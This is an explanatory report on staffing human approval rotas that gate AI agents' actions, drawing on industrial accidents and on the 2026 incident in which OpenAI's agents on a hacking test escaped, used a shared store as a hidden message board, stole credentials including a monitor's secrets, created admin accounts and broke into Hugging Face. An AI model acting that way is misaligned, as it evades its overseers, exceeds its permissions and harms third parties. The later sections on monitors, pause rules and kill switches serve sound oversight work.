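Larson has no objection to follow-the-sun rotas for providing a service, which he defines as carrying out a repeatable and well-documented process. His objection applies to handling exceptions, which are new problems that need deep knowledge. Many approvals are services in this sense, such as checking that a database has a recent backup and that its owner has agreed to the deletion. Working out why an agent is trying to delete a database that nobody mentioned is an exception. A company could send service requests to whichever office is open and hold exceptions for the team that owns the system.

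His objection about lost context is harder to answer. Someone who doesn't know what changed yesterday may misread what is happening today. This is less of a problem for approval requests than for outages, because the gate can attach the evidence to a request, whereas an engineer facing an outage has to find out what evidence is relevant. But the gate can attach only what somebody recorded. If a customer phoned on Tuesday to say they still needed the old database, and the employee who took the call didn't record it, the approver in the other region will see what looks like an ordinary deletion.

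Larson also dislikes separating the people who build a product from those who maintain it, because their incentives diverge and one group tends to have lower status. Some separation is desirable for approvals, since the team that wants a job finished is a poor judge of whether it should go ahead. But an office that only answers another office's night requests will probably learn little about the system and have little say in how it works. Giving each region some systems of its own would help with both problems.

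### Fourteen handovers a week

A team that changes its on-call engineer once a week has one handover a week. With two 12-hour shifts a day it has fourteen, and Larson says the extra handovers lead to more errors. He adds that handovers in medicine probably do more harm than long shifts, but cites no study.

If duty changes at 06:00 and 18:00, a fault that stays open from Friday at 18:30 to Monday at 09:00 goes through five handovers. If each handover passes on a given detail 95% of the time, the chance that the detail is still known on Monday is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over a week's fourteen handovers, it is 49%. This assumes that a forgotten detail never comes back, which is too pessimistic if the same two people alternate all week. The engineer who hands over the fault on Saturday morning is back on duty that evening and may notice that something is missing from the notes. A written log that nobody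 has to retell improves the odds much more.

The SREcon talk recommends shorter turns because a week is a long time to be the first person called. It suggests splitting the week into turns of two, three or four days and warns that changing every day might be too often. Experience of follow-the-sun rotas is also mixed. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation* gives a first-hand account of one that worked well between Europe and California. Larson's rota at Uber failed, but he gives no count of errors, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was having fourteen handovers or doing them poorly.

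### The Enbridge oil spill

A pipeline accident in Michigan shows how much a poor handover can matter, and how easy it is to blame the handover for too much. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the accident. A pipe belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge split near the town of Marshall at 17:58 on Sunday 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Enbridge did not find out for more than 17 hours, which included two shift changes. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

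Enbridge ran the pipeline from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, where people were awake and at their desks throughout. Several alarms appeared within five minutes. One, from a program that compares the amount of oil entering the pipe with the amount leaving it, indicated a large leak. An analyst decided that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe. The alarm then cleared, which seemed to confirm this, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. The program's leak alarms always clear after a shutdown because the oil stops flowing.

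The next shift took over between 20:00 and 20:30. Enbridge's procedure listed what staff had to tell each other but did not require a written record. The new supervisor later said nobody had mentioned the shutdown, the restart planned for the morning or the leak alarm. The new operator knew about the restart and a closed pumping station, but not the alarms. According to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the alarms had also disappeared from the screens by then.

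At 04:04 the operator restarted the pipeline. Low pressure did not surprise him, because he expected the closed station to make the start difficult. The leak alarm came back within eight minutes. Enbridge's rule was to stop if a bubble persisted for ten minutes, but the staff consulted a draft procedure that allowed longer and kept pumping for about an hour. The operator told a colleague that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking. He was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons. The staff stopped the pumps, then restarted them at 07:20 for another half hour.

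A gas company employee telephoned at 11:17 to report oil on the ground, and Enbridge began closing valves within five minutes. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the oil spilled, so the spill would have been about a fifth of the size if the night shift had refused to restart the pipeline.

The handover made the accident worse, but a fuller one might not have prevented it. The outgoing staff believed the vapour bubble explanation and would probably have passed it on along with the alarms. The night shift then had alarms of its own, suspected a leak, and carried on. Canada's National Energy Board blamed repeated misreading of the alarms and a failure to follow approved procedures. These colleagues worked in one building and could talk face to face, so the case is weak evidence about how much harder a handover between continents would be.

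A change of shift can also help, because the new staff have not yet settled on an explanation. This only works if they receive the evidence as well as the conclusion. An operator would have had a much better reason to question the restart if they had known that the pressure dropped to zero at the moment of a leak alarm and stayed there for ten hours. The local emergency service missed a similar chance to reconsider. Firefighters searched for the source of a strong smell on Sunday evening and found nothing, and the dispatcher told later callers that a crew had already responded.

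### Can another region's staff stand in?

A follow-the-sun rota assumes that an approver in one region can replace an approver in another. The fall in the pound on 7 October 2016 suggests that this isn't always true. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, describe a fall of nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, most of which reversed within ten minutes. It began at 00:07 in London, just after 08:00 in Tokyo, when most specialist sterling traders were off duty.

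The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, found several causes in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). Some firms had to sell pounds as the price fell to limit their losses on options, and automatic orders to sell at set prices may have added to the selling. A futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for ten seconds, and firms that relied on its prices withdrew from the market. BIS also thinks the staff on duty made the fall worse, because they had less experience of sterling, smaller risk limits, and less knowledge of which trading programs suited the conditions.

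BIS makes this last point cautiously and does not measure how much this factor contributed. As in the yen's jump in 2019, the first move was too fast for anyone to assess. Experience would have mattered more in the following minutes, when traders had to decide whether to switch their programs off or start buying. Waking a specialist in London would not have helped much, because most of the fall had reversed before one could have logged in.

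It makes sense to give a stand-in smaller limits, but their effect depends on what happens when the stand-in does nothing. If an approver in California may refuse a European deletion but not approve it, the database is safe until morning. In a falling market, though, prices fall further when many traders with small limits all stop buying.

An invented example shows when a second site is worth having. Suppose the local expert is asleep when a request arrives and needs 45 minutes to give a sound answer. The distant approver can decide 80% of requests, and needs 8 minutes either to decide or to recognise that they can't. The table gives the share of night requests that get a competent decision in time.

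| Response deadline | Local expert alone | Distant approver alone | Distant approver, then the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The second site is much better than waking the expert when the deadline is short, but when the deadline is long it is worse unless it can still call the expert. In that case, the expert gets one call for every five requests. A follow-the-sun rota with the local expert at the end of the escalation chain is therefore probably best for most companies. The expert is still woken sometimes, but much less often.

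The table's figures hold only if the distant approver recognizes which requests they don't understand. If they also approve the remaining 20%, the gate releases actions it would have held with nobody on duty. A company can reduce this danger by listing the types of request each site may approve and automatically sending everything else to the expert. It can also have the distant approver work alongside the expert during the day for a few weeks before taking any nights alone.

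### What a handover must pass on

The outgoing approver has to pass on open approvals, temporary permissions and anything odd they have noticed. The table shows what a European approver might write for a Californian colleague at 18:00 UTC on a Friday.

| Type of entry | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open approval | The agent asked at 16:40 to delete a customer's database. Refused, because the customer logged in on Tuesday. It may ask again. | The Californian approves the second request. |
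| Temporary permission | The agent may restart the payment server without approval until 20:00 UTC. The Californian approver must check that this has ended. | The agent keeps the permission all weekend. |
| Known oddity | A backup alarm sounded at 15:10 and cleared at 15:12. Cause unknown. The latest backup file is empty. | The Californian approves a deletion, trusting a backup that contains nothing. |

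The handover note's list of open approvals should include recent refusals and the reasons for them. Otherwise an agent that tries again after a refusal can get a different answer just because the shift has changed. For requests still waiting, the note should give the response deadline and what the outgoing approver has already checked, so that the next approver doesn't use up the remaining time repeating those checks.

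Temporary permissions include muted alarms, bypassed checks and any exception to a normal rule. Each needs an end time and a named person to confirm that it has ended. Informal exceptions belong on the list because, as the draft procedure at Enbridge shows, a rule to stop after ten minutes protects nobody if the staff on one shift believe they may ignore it.

Oddities are the easiest things to leave out of a handover note, because the outgoing approver has often already explained them in their own mind. The note should separate what happened from what someone thinks it means. "Pressure at Marshall zero since 17:58, leak alarm cleared after the pumps stopped" would have given Enbridge's night shift something to investigate, while "column separation" would have implied that there was nothing to do. Cleared alarms should stay on the list until someone has found the cause.

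Software can fill in much of this. Google uses a web-based tool to hand over roles during an incident and record its status, and a gate already has a record of which requests are open and which permissions it has granted. People have to add telephone calls, suspicions and the reasons for refusals.

The gate should also transfer duty only when the incoming approver accepts it, not automatically at the scheduled time. If nobody in California has accepted by 18:00 UTC, the European approver stays on duty and the gate pages the next Californian on the list. Until someone accepts, the gate shouldn't start any job that would still need supervision after the latest time the European approver can stay. The three-hour database change from the earlier example could then start at 17:00 UTC only if the Californian had already read the notes and agreed to watch the last two hours.

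## Why does the person named on the rota sometimes fail to respond?

An approver who has accepted duty and read the handover notes can still fail to decide on a request. The phone may be on silent, a password may have expired, or the approver may read the request and mistake it for something harmless. The rota doesn't record these failures, so nominal coverage stays at 100%.

### Eight links between a request and a decision

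Eight things have to go right before a request gets a competent decision in time. The table shows how each could go wrong with the Friday deletion.

| Link | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rota lists the right person | Two approvers swapped shifts and told nobody |
| The gate sends the message | The paging service is down |
| The message arrives | The approver is in a basement restaurant with no signal |
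| The approver is awake and fit to decide | The approver has flu and has taken something to help them sleep |
| The approver understands the request | The customer's database has almost the same name as a test database |
| The approver has the authority | A manager added the approver to the rota but not to the gate's own list |
| The approver has access | Logging in requires a security key that is in the office |
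| The approver acts before the deadline | The gate cancels the request after 30 minutes, and the approver answers after 35 |

Suppose each of the eight links holds 97% of the time when all the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds 0.97⁸, or about 78%, of the time, so about 22 requests in 100 fail. For the whole chain to hold 99% of the time, each link would have to hold 99.87% of the time, failing only about once in 800 requests. The 97% is invented, and a real company's links would differ from one another.

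One weak link limits how much improving the others can help. If approvers understand only 80% of the requests that reach them and each of the other seven links holds 97% of the time, the whole chain holds 65% of the time. Raising those seven to 99% increases that to 75%, but even perfect phones, rotas and logins could not raise it above 80%.

### When two people fail together

Adding a second, equally reliable approver raises the success rate from 78% to 95%, because a request now fails only if both people do. This assumes that the deadline leaves time to try both and that the gate can detect when the first person has failed. It can't detect the failure if that person misunderstands the request and approves it. If every such mistake ends the escalation, the success rate rises only to about 93%.

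The least realistic assumption is that the two people fail independently. A *shared cause* is anything that stops both at once, such as a network failure or a common holiday. Suppose there is one on 10% of occasions, and each person's overall success rate is still 78%. On the other 90% of occasions, each person must then succeed 0.784 / 0.9 = 87.1% of the time and fail 12.9% of the time. If those remaining failures are independent, the pair's success rate is

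0.9 × (1 − 0.129²) = 88.5%

The pair now fails 11.5% of the time instead of 4.7%. A company that tested one approver at a time wouldn't notice the increase, since each would still answer 78% of the test requests.

| Arrangement | Requests decided in time |
|---|---|
| One approver | 78.4% |
| Two approvers, independent failures | 95.3% |
| Two approvers, shared cause on 10% of occasions | 88.5% |
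| Three approvers, shared cause on 10% of occasions | 89.8% |
| Ten approvers, shared cause on 10% of occasions | 90.0% |
| Two approvers, shared cause on 5% of occasions | 93.4% |

The last row assumes that each person still succeeds 87.1% of the time when the shared cause is absent. Halving the shared cause then helps almost four times as much as adding a third approver. It may also be much cheaper if it only requires a second SIM card for each approver.

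Most well-documented failures come from disaster investigations, which explain how contact failed in a particular case but not how often such failures happen. A study of hospital pagers is an exception.

### Hospital pages sent to doctors who were off duty

In *Frequency and clinical importance of pages sent to the wrong physician*, Wong, Quan and colleagues (2009) counted how often staff at two Toronto hospitals paged the wrong doctor. According to HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark*, they reviewed two months of records from early 2008 and found that 14% of pages sent within the hospitals went to a doctor who was off duty and out of the building.

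The study covered more than 10,000 pages, and Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that 47% of the misdirected ones were urgent. That works out to at least 1,400 misdirected pages, with about 660 urgent ones, or 11 urgent pages misdirected a day. HealthLeaders Media's *Paging study finds that the doctor is often out* (2009) mentions an urgent page about a patient with dangerously high blood sugar who needed medication.

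In the case Wong described to HealthDay, the right doctor had been available all day, but someone had made a mistake when copying the correct paper rota onto a whiteboard. Checking the hospital's coverage on paper would not have revealed the problem.

If 14% of requests went to the wrong person and each of the other seven links held 97% of the time, the chain in the invented example would hold 69% of the time instead of 78%. A second approver would help less than expected if both names came from the same whiteboard.

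The study did not measure patient outcomes, and HCPLive cautions that two hospitals over a short period can't represent all hospitals. Many of these errors probably caused only a delay, because a nurse who gets no answer can ask a colleague whom to call. A gate, however, can only follow its escalation chain, which may come from the same faulty copy of the rota.

Some hospitals responded by giving nurses a standard system for paging doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Getting the message* (2011) describes a project at Wong's hospital to reduce misdirected pages.

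Scheduling software makes the whiteboard unnecessary, but the same mistake can happen if a manager keeps the real rota in a spreadsheet and updates the paging system by hand. A gate should read the rota that people use. It should also let someone who receives a request by mistake reply that they are off duty, so it can try the next person without waiting for the timer.

### Rogers: the responders' phones failed too

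Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, had an emergency plan in July 2022, but its staff needed the company's own network to carry it out. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, Rogers staff deleted a filter during an upgrade at 04:43 on Friday 8 July. The filter had limited how much routing data reached the routers at the centre of the network, and those routers began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took about a day to restore most of it.

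Rogers correctly put the outage in its most serious category, which required a fully staffed emergency operations centre. But most of the staff relied on Rogers for their own mobile and internet connections, so the company had trouble calling them in, however accurate its list of names was.

Staff reached the network operations centre just over two hours after the Rogers outage began. The company had only a limited number of SIM cards from other carriers and took nearly five hours to send some to its remote sites. It did not notify Canada's 911 service providers until 08:39, almost four hours after the fault, and said this was because the operations centre had no connection.

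The outage also cut off engineers' remote access to the routers, because the management network they normally used depended on the part of the network that had failed. Rogers had to send people to the sites. Without the routers' error logs, engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, which made it harder to know which one to undo.

More people on the rota would have made little difference if they also had Rogers phones. Rogers has since given everyone on its incident and crisis teams a backup connection from another provider. It has also built a separate management network and connected its operations centre through other companies. Xona Partners consider these measures satisfactory but recommend more drills, because a realistic drill would probably have exposed the problem beforehand.

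A software company has the same weakness if its paging service, its login system and the database its agent needs approval to delete all run in one data centre. An outage there could stop the request from arriving and lock out an approver who learned of the request some other way. Every step of the backup route to the approver has to be independent of the main route, because two paging services offer little protection if both send messages to the same phone on the same network.

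Rogers had also relaxed its checks before the change that caused the outage. The upgrade had seven phases, and the company first rated it as high risk. After the early phases went well, a formula that took past success into account lowered the rating, and the sixth phase counted as low risk. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get more senior approval. A gate that moves actions into a routine tier after a few successes could fail in the same way, because those successes are weak evidence about an action that changes something different.

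### Optus: engineers saw the alerts and dismissed them

On 18 September 2025, engineers at the Australian phone company Optus and its contractor Nokia were on duty and alerts reached both companies, but neither group realised that emergency calls were failing.

Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. Nokia was upgrading 18 of Optus's firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, an engineer took the firewall out of service without redirecting its traffic. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, but calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, were not. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over almost 14 hours, and that two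 deaths were related to them.

The engineer had isolated the firewall as a precaution because they doubted the procedure, a step staff had not taken in the six previous upgrades of the same type. An approver who asks for an extra safety step can likewise introduce a fault that nobody planned for.

Nokia's engineers assumed that their alert was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained their alert, but nobody investigated further. The staff who checked the completed upgrade also missed a rise in failed calls. According to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, Optus took about 13 hours to learn of the problem. Nobody had told its call centre about an outage, so staff there probably had little reason to see a customer's complaint as a sign of one. The networks team also did not hand the problem over to the crisis team.

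Even then, Optus underestimated the scale. According to emails in the Department of Infrastructure's *Optus email chain* (2025), it told government officials at 14:52 that day that service was back to normal and that 10 calls might have been affected, but the true number was about 45 times as high.

Telstra, which runs the national emergency-call platform and might have caught the fault, saw nothing unusual on its displays. It told a parliamentary inquiry that 66 of the affected phones had connected through other networks over 14 hours, too few to stand out (iTnews, *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*). Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Three in four calls were failing in the affected part of the network, but that was only about 32 failed calls an hour on average. Regional figures would have made the failure much easier to see.

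Schott's review attributes the mistakes to carelessness and a failure to follow procedure. It calls it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of an upgrade, when the upgrade itself might have caused a real fault. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts are often ambiguous, that the engineers followed the procedure they were given, and that the review never examines why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

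If upgrades set off 20 alerts and 19 are harmless, an engineer who dismisses all 20 is right 95% of the time but misses the only one that matters. Telling that engineer to be more careful won't help much without a quick way to distinguish the alerts. A test call from the affected area would probably have distinguished them, although Australian rules require phone companies to minimise emergency calls that aren't genuine. For an agent's clean-up job, the equivalent is to check that customers can still open their records before anyone dismisses an alarm as a side effect of the job.

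Optus accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, according to Michael West Media. It also raised the time a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call from 10 seconds back to 600, having earlier cut it to fix a problem with one type of phone. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reported that the company's chairman also promised financial penalties for responsible staff and dismissal in some cases. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that it had breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The threat of punishment may make engineers take alerts more seriously, but it could also make them slower to admit that their own work caused a fault.

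### Überlingen: the second controller was resting

At 23:35 local time on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both were under the control of an air traffic centre in Zurich run by the Swiss company Skyguide. The German accident investigators, the BFU, found that the rota listed two controllers that night but only one was in the control room (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

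The second controller had gone to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes earlier. The lounge was out of earshot, so a colleague would have had to phone. The night shift had once had three controllers, two at their desks and one on a break. When staff shortages reduced it to two, the long breaks continued, so on quiet nights only one of the two controllers on the rota was working. Managers tolerated this for years.

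A delayed airliner was approaching the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen that night, so the remaining controller had to move between two screens and two radio frequencies. Technicians working on the systems had switched off the direct phone lines to other centres, and the backup phone system was faulty. Their work had also disabled the visual warning of a possible collision, and nobody had told the controller. The warning would have appeared on both screens about two and a half minutes before the crash.

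By the report's timings, the controller had about four minutes to respond. The cargo plane reached the passenger jet's altitude at 23:29:50, and he had until 23:33:49 to order a normal descent that would keep the planes the required distance apart. He told the passenger jet to descend at 23:34:49, one minute too late and 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after that instruction, automatic systems on the two planes told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The passenger jet's crew kept following the controller, so both planes descended.

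A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, had received an automatic warning at 23:33:24. Staff there tried 11 times to phone Zurich, starting almost two minutes before the crash. The direct lines came back at 23:34:37, but the Zurich controller did not answer the calls that got through after that. He was busy with the aircraft, and nobody had told him that the phones were working again. The Karlsruhe staff did not warn the pilots by radio, because their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first.

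The controller in the lounge did not respond because nobody sent a message. The controller on duty thought he could manage three aircraft, and BFU agrees that this would generally have been possible. By the time the phone trouble made the job much harder, it was too late to call for help. BFU adds that he would probably have had to overcome a reluctance to disturb a colleague's rest.

An earlier call might have saved the aircraft, but one made during the last four minutes probably would not have. The colleague would have had to walk back, perhaps still groggy, and work out what was happening on two screens. Someone resting in another room can cover a 30-minute deadline but not a four-minute one.

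Relying on an overloaded person to ask for help is also risky, because they may be too busy to notice that they need it. Zurich could have required both controllers to stay whenever technicians were working on the systems. A gate can similarly call a second approver automatically when several requests are waiting or part of the monitoring is switched off.

Two other qualified people were in the control room, one to coordinate with the technicians and one to manage the systems. The controller did not know their roles and did not ask for their help. Extra staff do little to help an approver who doesn't know what they are there to do.

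In 2003 the BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with more staff to cover breaks and another controller for approaches to Friedrichshafen. Skyguide later used three controllers for the work that one had been doing alone, according to Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a court convicted three managers and the maintenance project's leader, and acquitted the controller who had been resting.

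## What do AI companies' incidents show about on-call response?

The Optus engineers dismissed an alert because they thought planned work explained it. On-call staff at OpenAI made a similar judgement in June 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skills, and the AI agents taking it had begun to act outside the test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

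### OpenAI's response from May to July 2026

The dates in the table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Saturday | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the run need not stop |
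| 4–5 July | Saturday–Sunday | Agents overload a shared service, and staff open a security incident |
| 7 July | Tuesday | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Saturday–Monday | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Friday | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Sunday | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin to stop the runs at 17:37 |
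| 20 July | Monday | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI is the only source for most of this. It asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. All three alerts that staff investigated fell outside those dates.

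The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to agents on the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The mistake was letting the run continue after responders had found out roughly what was going on.

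OpenAI gives the staff's advice but not their reasons. The alarm probably looked normal because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. As at Optus, the planned work had caused the alert, which made the harm easy to overlook. It would have been more useful to ask whether the agents were attacking only their assigned targets. On-call staff can answer this quickly if whoever starts a test provides a list of the systems it may touch.

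The staff may also have felt pressure not to interrupt the tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the break-in, that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. There is no evidence that the on-call staff knew about these emails, but employees often know what their managers want without seeing it in writing.

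On 5 July, staff investigated because the agents had knocked out a service that other people needed. While restoring it, they found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. Once they had identified this problem, they responded quickly. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

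However, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The on-call staff had discovered the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent use it in May. An oddity like this belongs in a handover note, which should also have said that the run was still going and that nobody had explained the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists both sightings among the signals that OpenAI missed.

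Deciding to restart a test needs at least as much care as deciding to stop it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC the next day. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the outage, but it might not have protected Hugging Face. If staff had then restarted the tests after fixing only the faults they knew about, the agents could have found another way out, as they did in July.

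### What happened while the alert of 19 July waited

By Sunday 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled the machine running their test environment, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Staff began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, at 17:37.

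In this report's terms, the response deadline was at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, the time OpenAI had before the agents read the secrets. The danger also went beyond the stolen passwords themselves, because an intruder who holds a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with the next alert.

The published times do not show why the response took so long. If nobody opened the alert for five hours, OpenAI needed more people on duty or a pager that was harder to miss. If someone opened it at once and spent five hours working out what it meant and how to stop the runs, a second person on call would have made little difference. OpenAI has since begun building a company-wide tool for halting tests quickly, which suggests that stopping them was difficult in July.

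The danger continued after 17:37, because staff did not delete the agents' new administrator account until 00:55 on Monday, more than seven hours later. Early that morning, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company that records only when it began to stop an agent will underestimate how long the agent could still do harm.

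### Did the weekend matter?

The dates of the alerts and the outage look suspicious. Staff investigated alerts on a Saturday and two Sundays, and the outage began on Independence Day, a US public holiday. If alerts fell on random days, all three would fall on a weekend only 2.3% of the time ((2/7)³ ≈ 0.023). However, OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing for any of this, or say in its account of the response how many people were on duty.

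This figure is less impressive than it looks because it depends on which dates one counts. OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem on Tuesday 7 July, when it restarted the tests, and on Friday 17 July, when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. With those two included, three of the five dates fall on a weekend. The chance of at least three doing so is 14% if the dates fell at random, so the days of the week alone don't prove anything.

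Details of the responses are more informative and count against a simple explanation based on weekends. On Saturday 27 June, people on call investigated. On Sunday 5 July, staff rebuilt a compromised service in an evening. From Monday 13 to Friday 17 July, an ordinary working week, nobody at OpenAI noticed that its agents had broken into another company.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, although it had started on a Saturday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the break-in earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

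The response on 19 July could still have been slow because it was a Sunday. If the person on call was in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the alert came at 05:03 local time and the runs began to stop at 10:37, which looks like someone waking up and starting work. But OpenAI has not published where the responders were or when they first saw the alert. It could settle the question by using its internal records to compare how long staff take to stop a run on weekdays and at weekends, over dozens of alerts instead of three.

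### OpenAI's new paging rules

OpenAI has since changed what it expects of on-call staff. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. The new rules first appeared a week earlier, on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Together with the technical report, these documents describe four measures:

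- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after it surfaces worrying behaviour.
- The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Anyone paged may end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
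- OpenAI is building a system to terminate tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond "within a short period of time".

The requirement to pause is probably the most important of the four. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have continued only by proving that the alarm was false, which was impossible because the agents were moving through the network. Staff can no longer decide that an alarm is real but acceptable. The rule also suits people who have just woken up, because pausing a test takes less thought than approving an action.

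If staff had followed the rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of a system in which AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions, and that day's alert came from a conventional security tool. A company with several alarm systems should apply the same pause rule to the most serious alerts from all of them.

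The published rule also does not make clear which of the three paged teams prevails if they disagree, for example if the research team considers an alarm false and the security team isn't sure. OpenAI has promised to define who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. The safest arrangement would let any one team pause the run but require all three to agree before it continues. A team that is slow to answer could then hold up a harmless test.

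When no one responds to a page about a test, terminating the test automatically is a reasonable default, because stopping it does little harm. How useful this is depends on what counts as a response. As with the muted alarms on ships, acknowledging a page should not stop the countdown to termination.

The rules also depend on the monitoring system detecting a problem. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the original incident.

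This is encouraging, but it is an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. An early alert is also not enough by itself. Staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in and far earlier than 30 hours, but they let the agents carry on.

### Measuring a response as three delays

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a measure that would make such incidents easier to compare. They call it *time-to-review-and-patch*, and it is the sum of three delays:

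time-to-review-and-patch = detection delay + review delay + mitigation delay

The detection delay runs from the agent's action until an AI monitor flags it. The review delay runs from the flag until a person starts to read it, and the mitigation delay runs from then until the person has dealt with the problem. The agent can keep working during all three delays, so Pistillo and colleagues describe this period as a temporary and unintended handover of control to the agent.

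They apply the measure to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 under the title *An Agent Used DNS to Reach an External Chatbot*. During training, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

The total is up to 168 minutes, of which the mitigation delay accounts for 150, or about 89%. A second person on call could have saved at most three minutes. The response was excellent by the usual on-call standard, which is how quickly someone answers, but the agent could still have carried on for nearly three hours. Even a timely decision would have had no effect until someone carried it out.

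OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule was already public by then, and 2.5 hours is five times as long. Staff may still have followed the rule, since they may have contained the agent before killing the run, or the alert may not have been in the most serious category. If a company reports only the time at which it killed a run, outsiders can't check whether it met its own deadline.

Since then OpenAI has concentrated on the mitigation delay. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing each answer. Once somebody stops a job, Control Room blocks that job's requests, and the model stops answering within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier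 permissions.

With this system, an incident like the one in September could end in about 46 minutes instead of 168, if the monitor took 15 minutes to flag the agent and staff used the full 30 minutes to decide. The monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, which would reduce the total to little more than the time it took to flag the agent.

Control Room also has a sensible rule for its own failure. If it breaks down or an intruder disables it, all requests to the models fail until staff restore it. In November, this rule already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room's main weakness is that it can't stop a model running outside it, so OpenAI keeps searching for such models.

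The detection delay is harder to shorten because frequent checks cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It checks its most advanced training runs whenever an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an agent that misbehaves just after a check could have half an hour before the next one.

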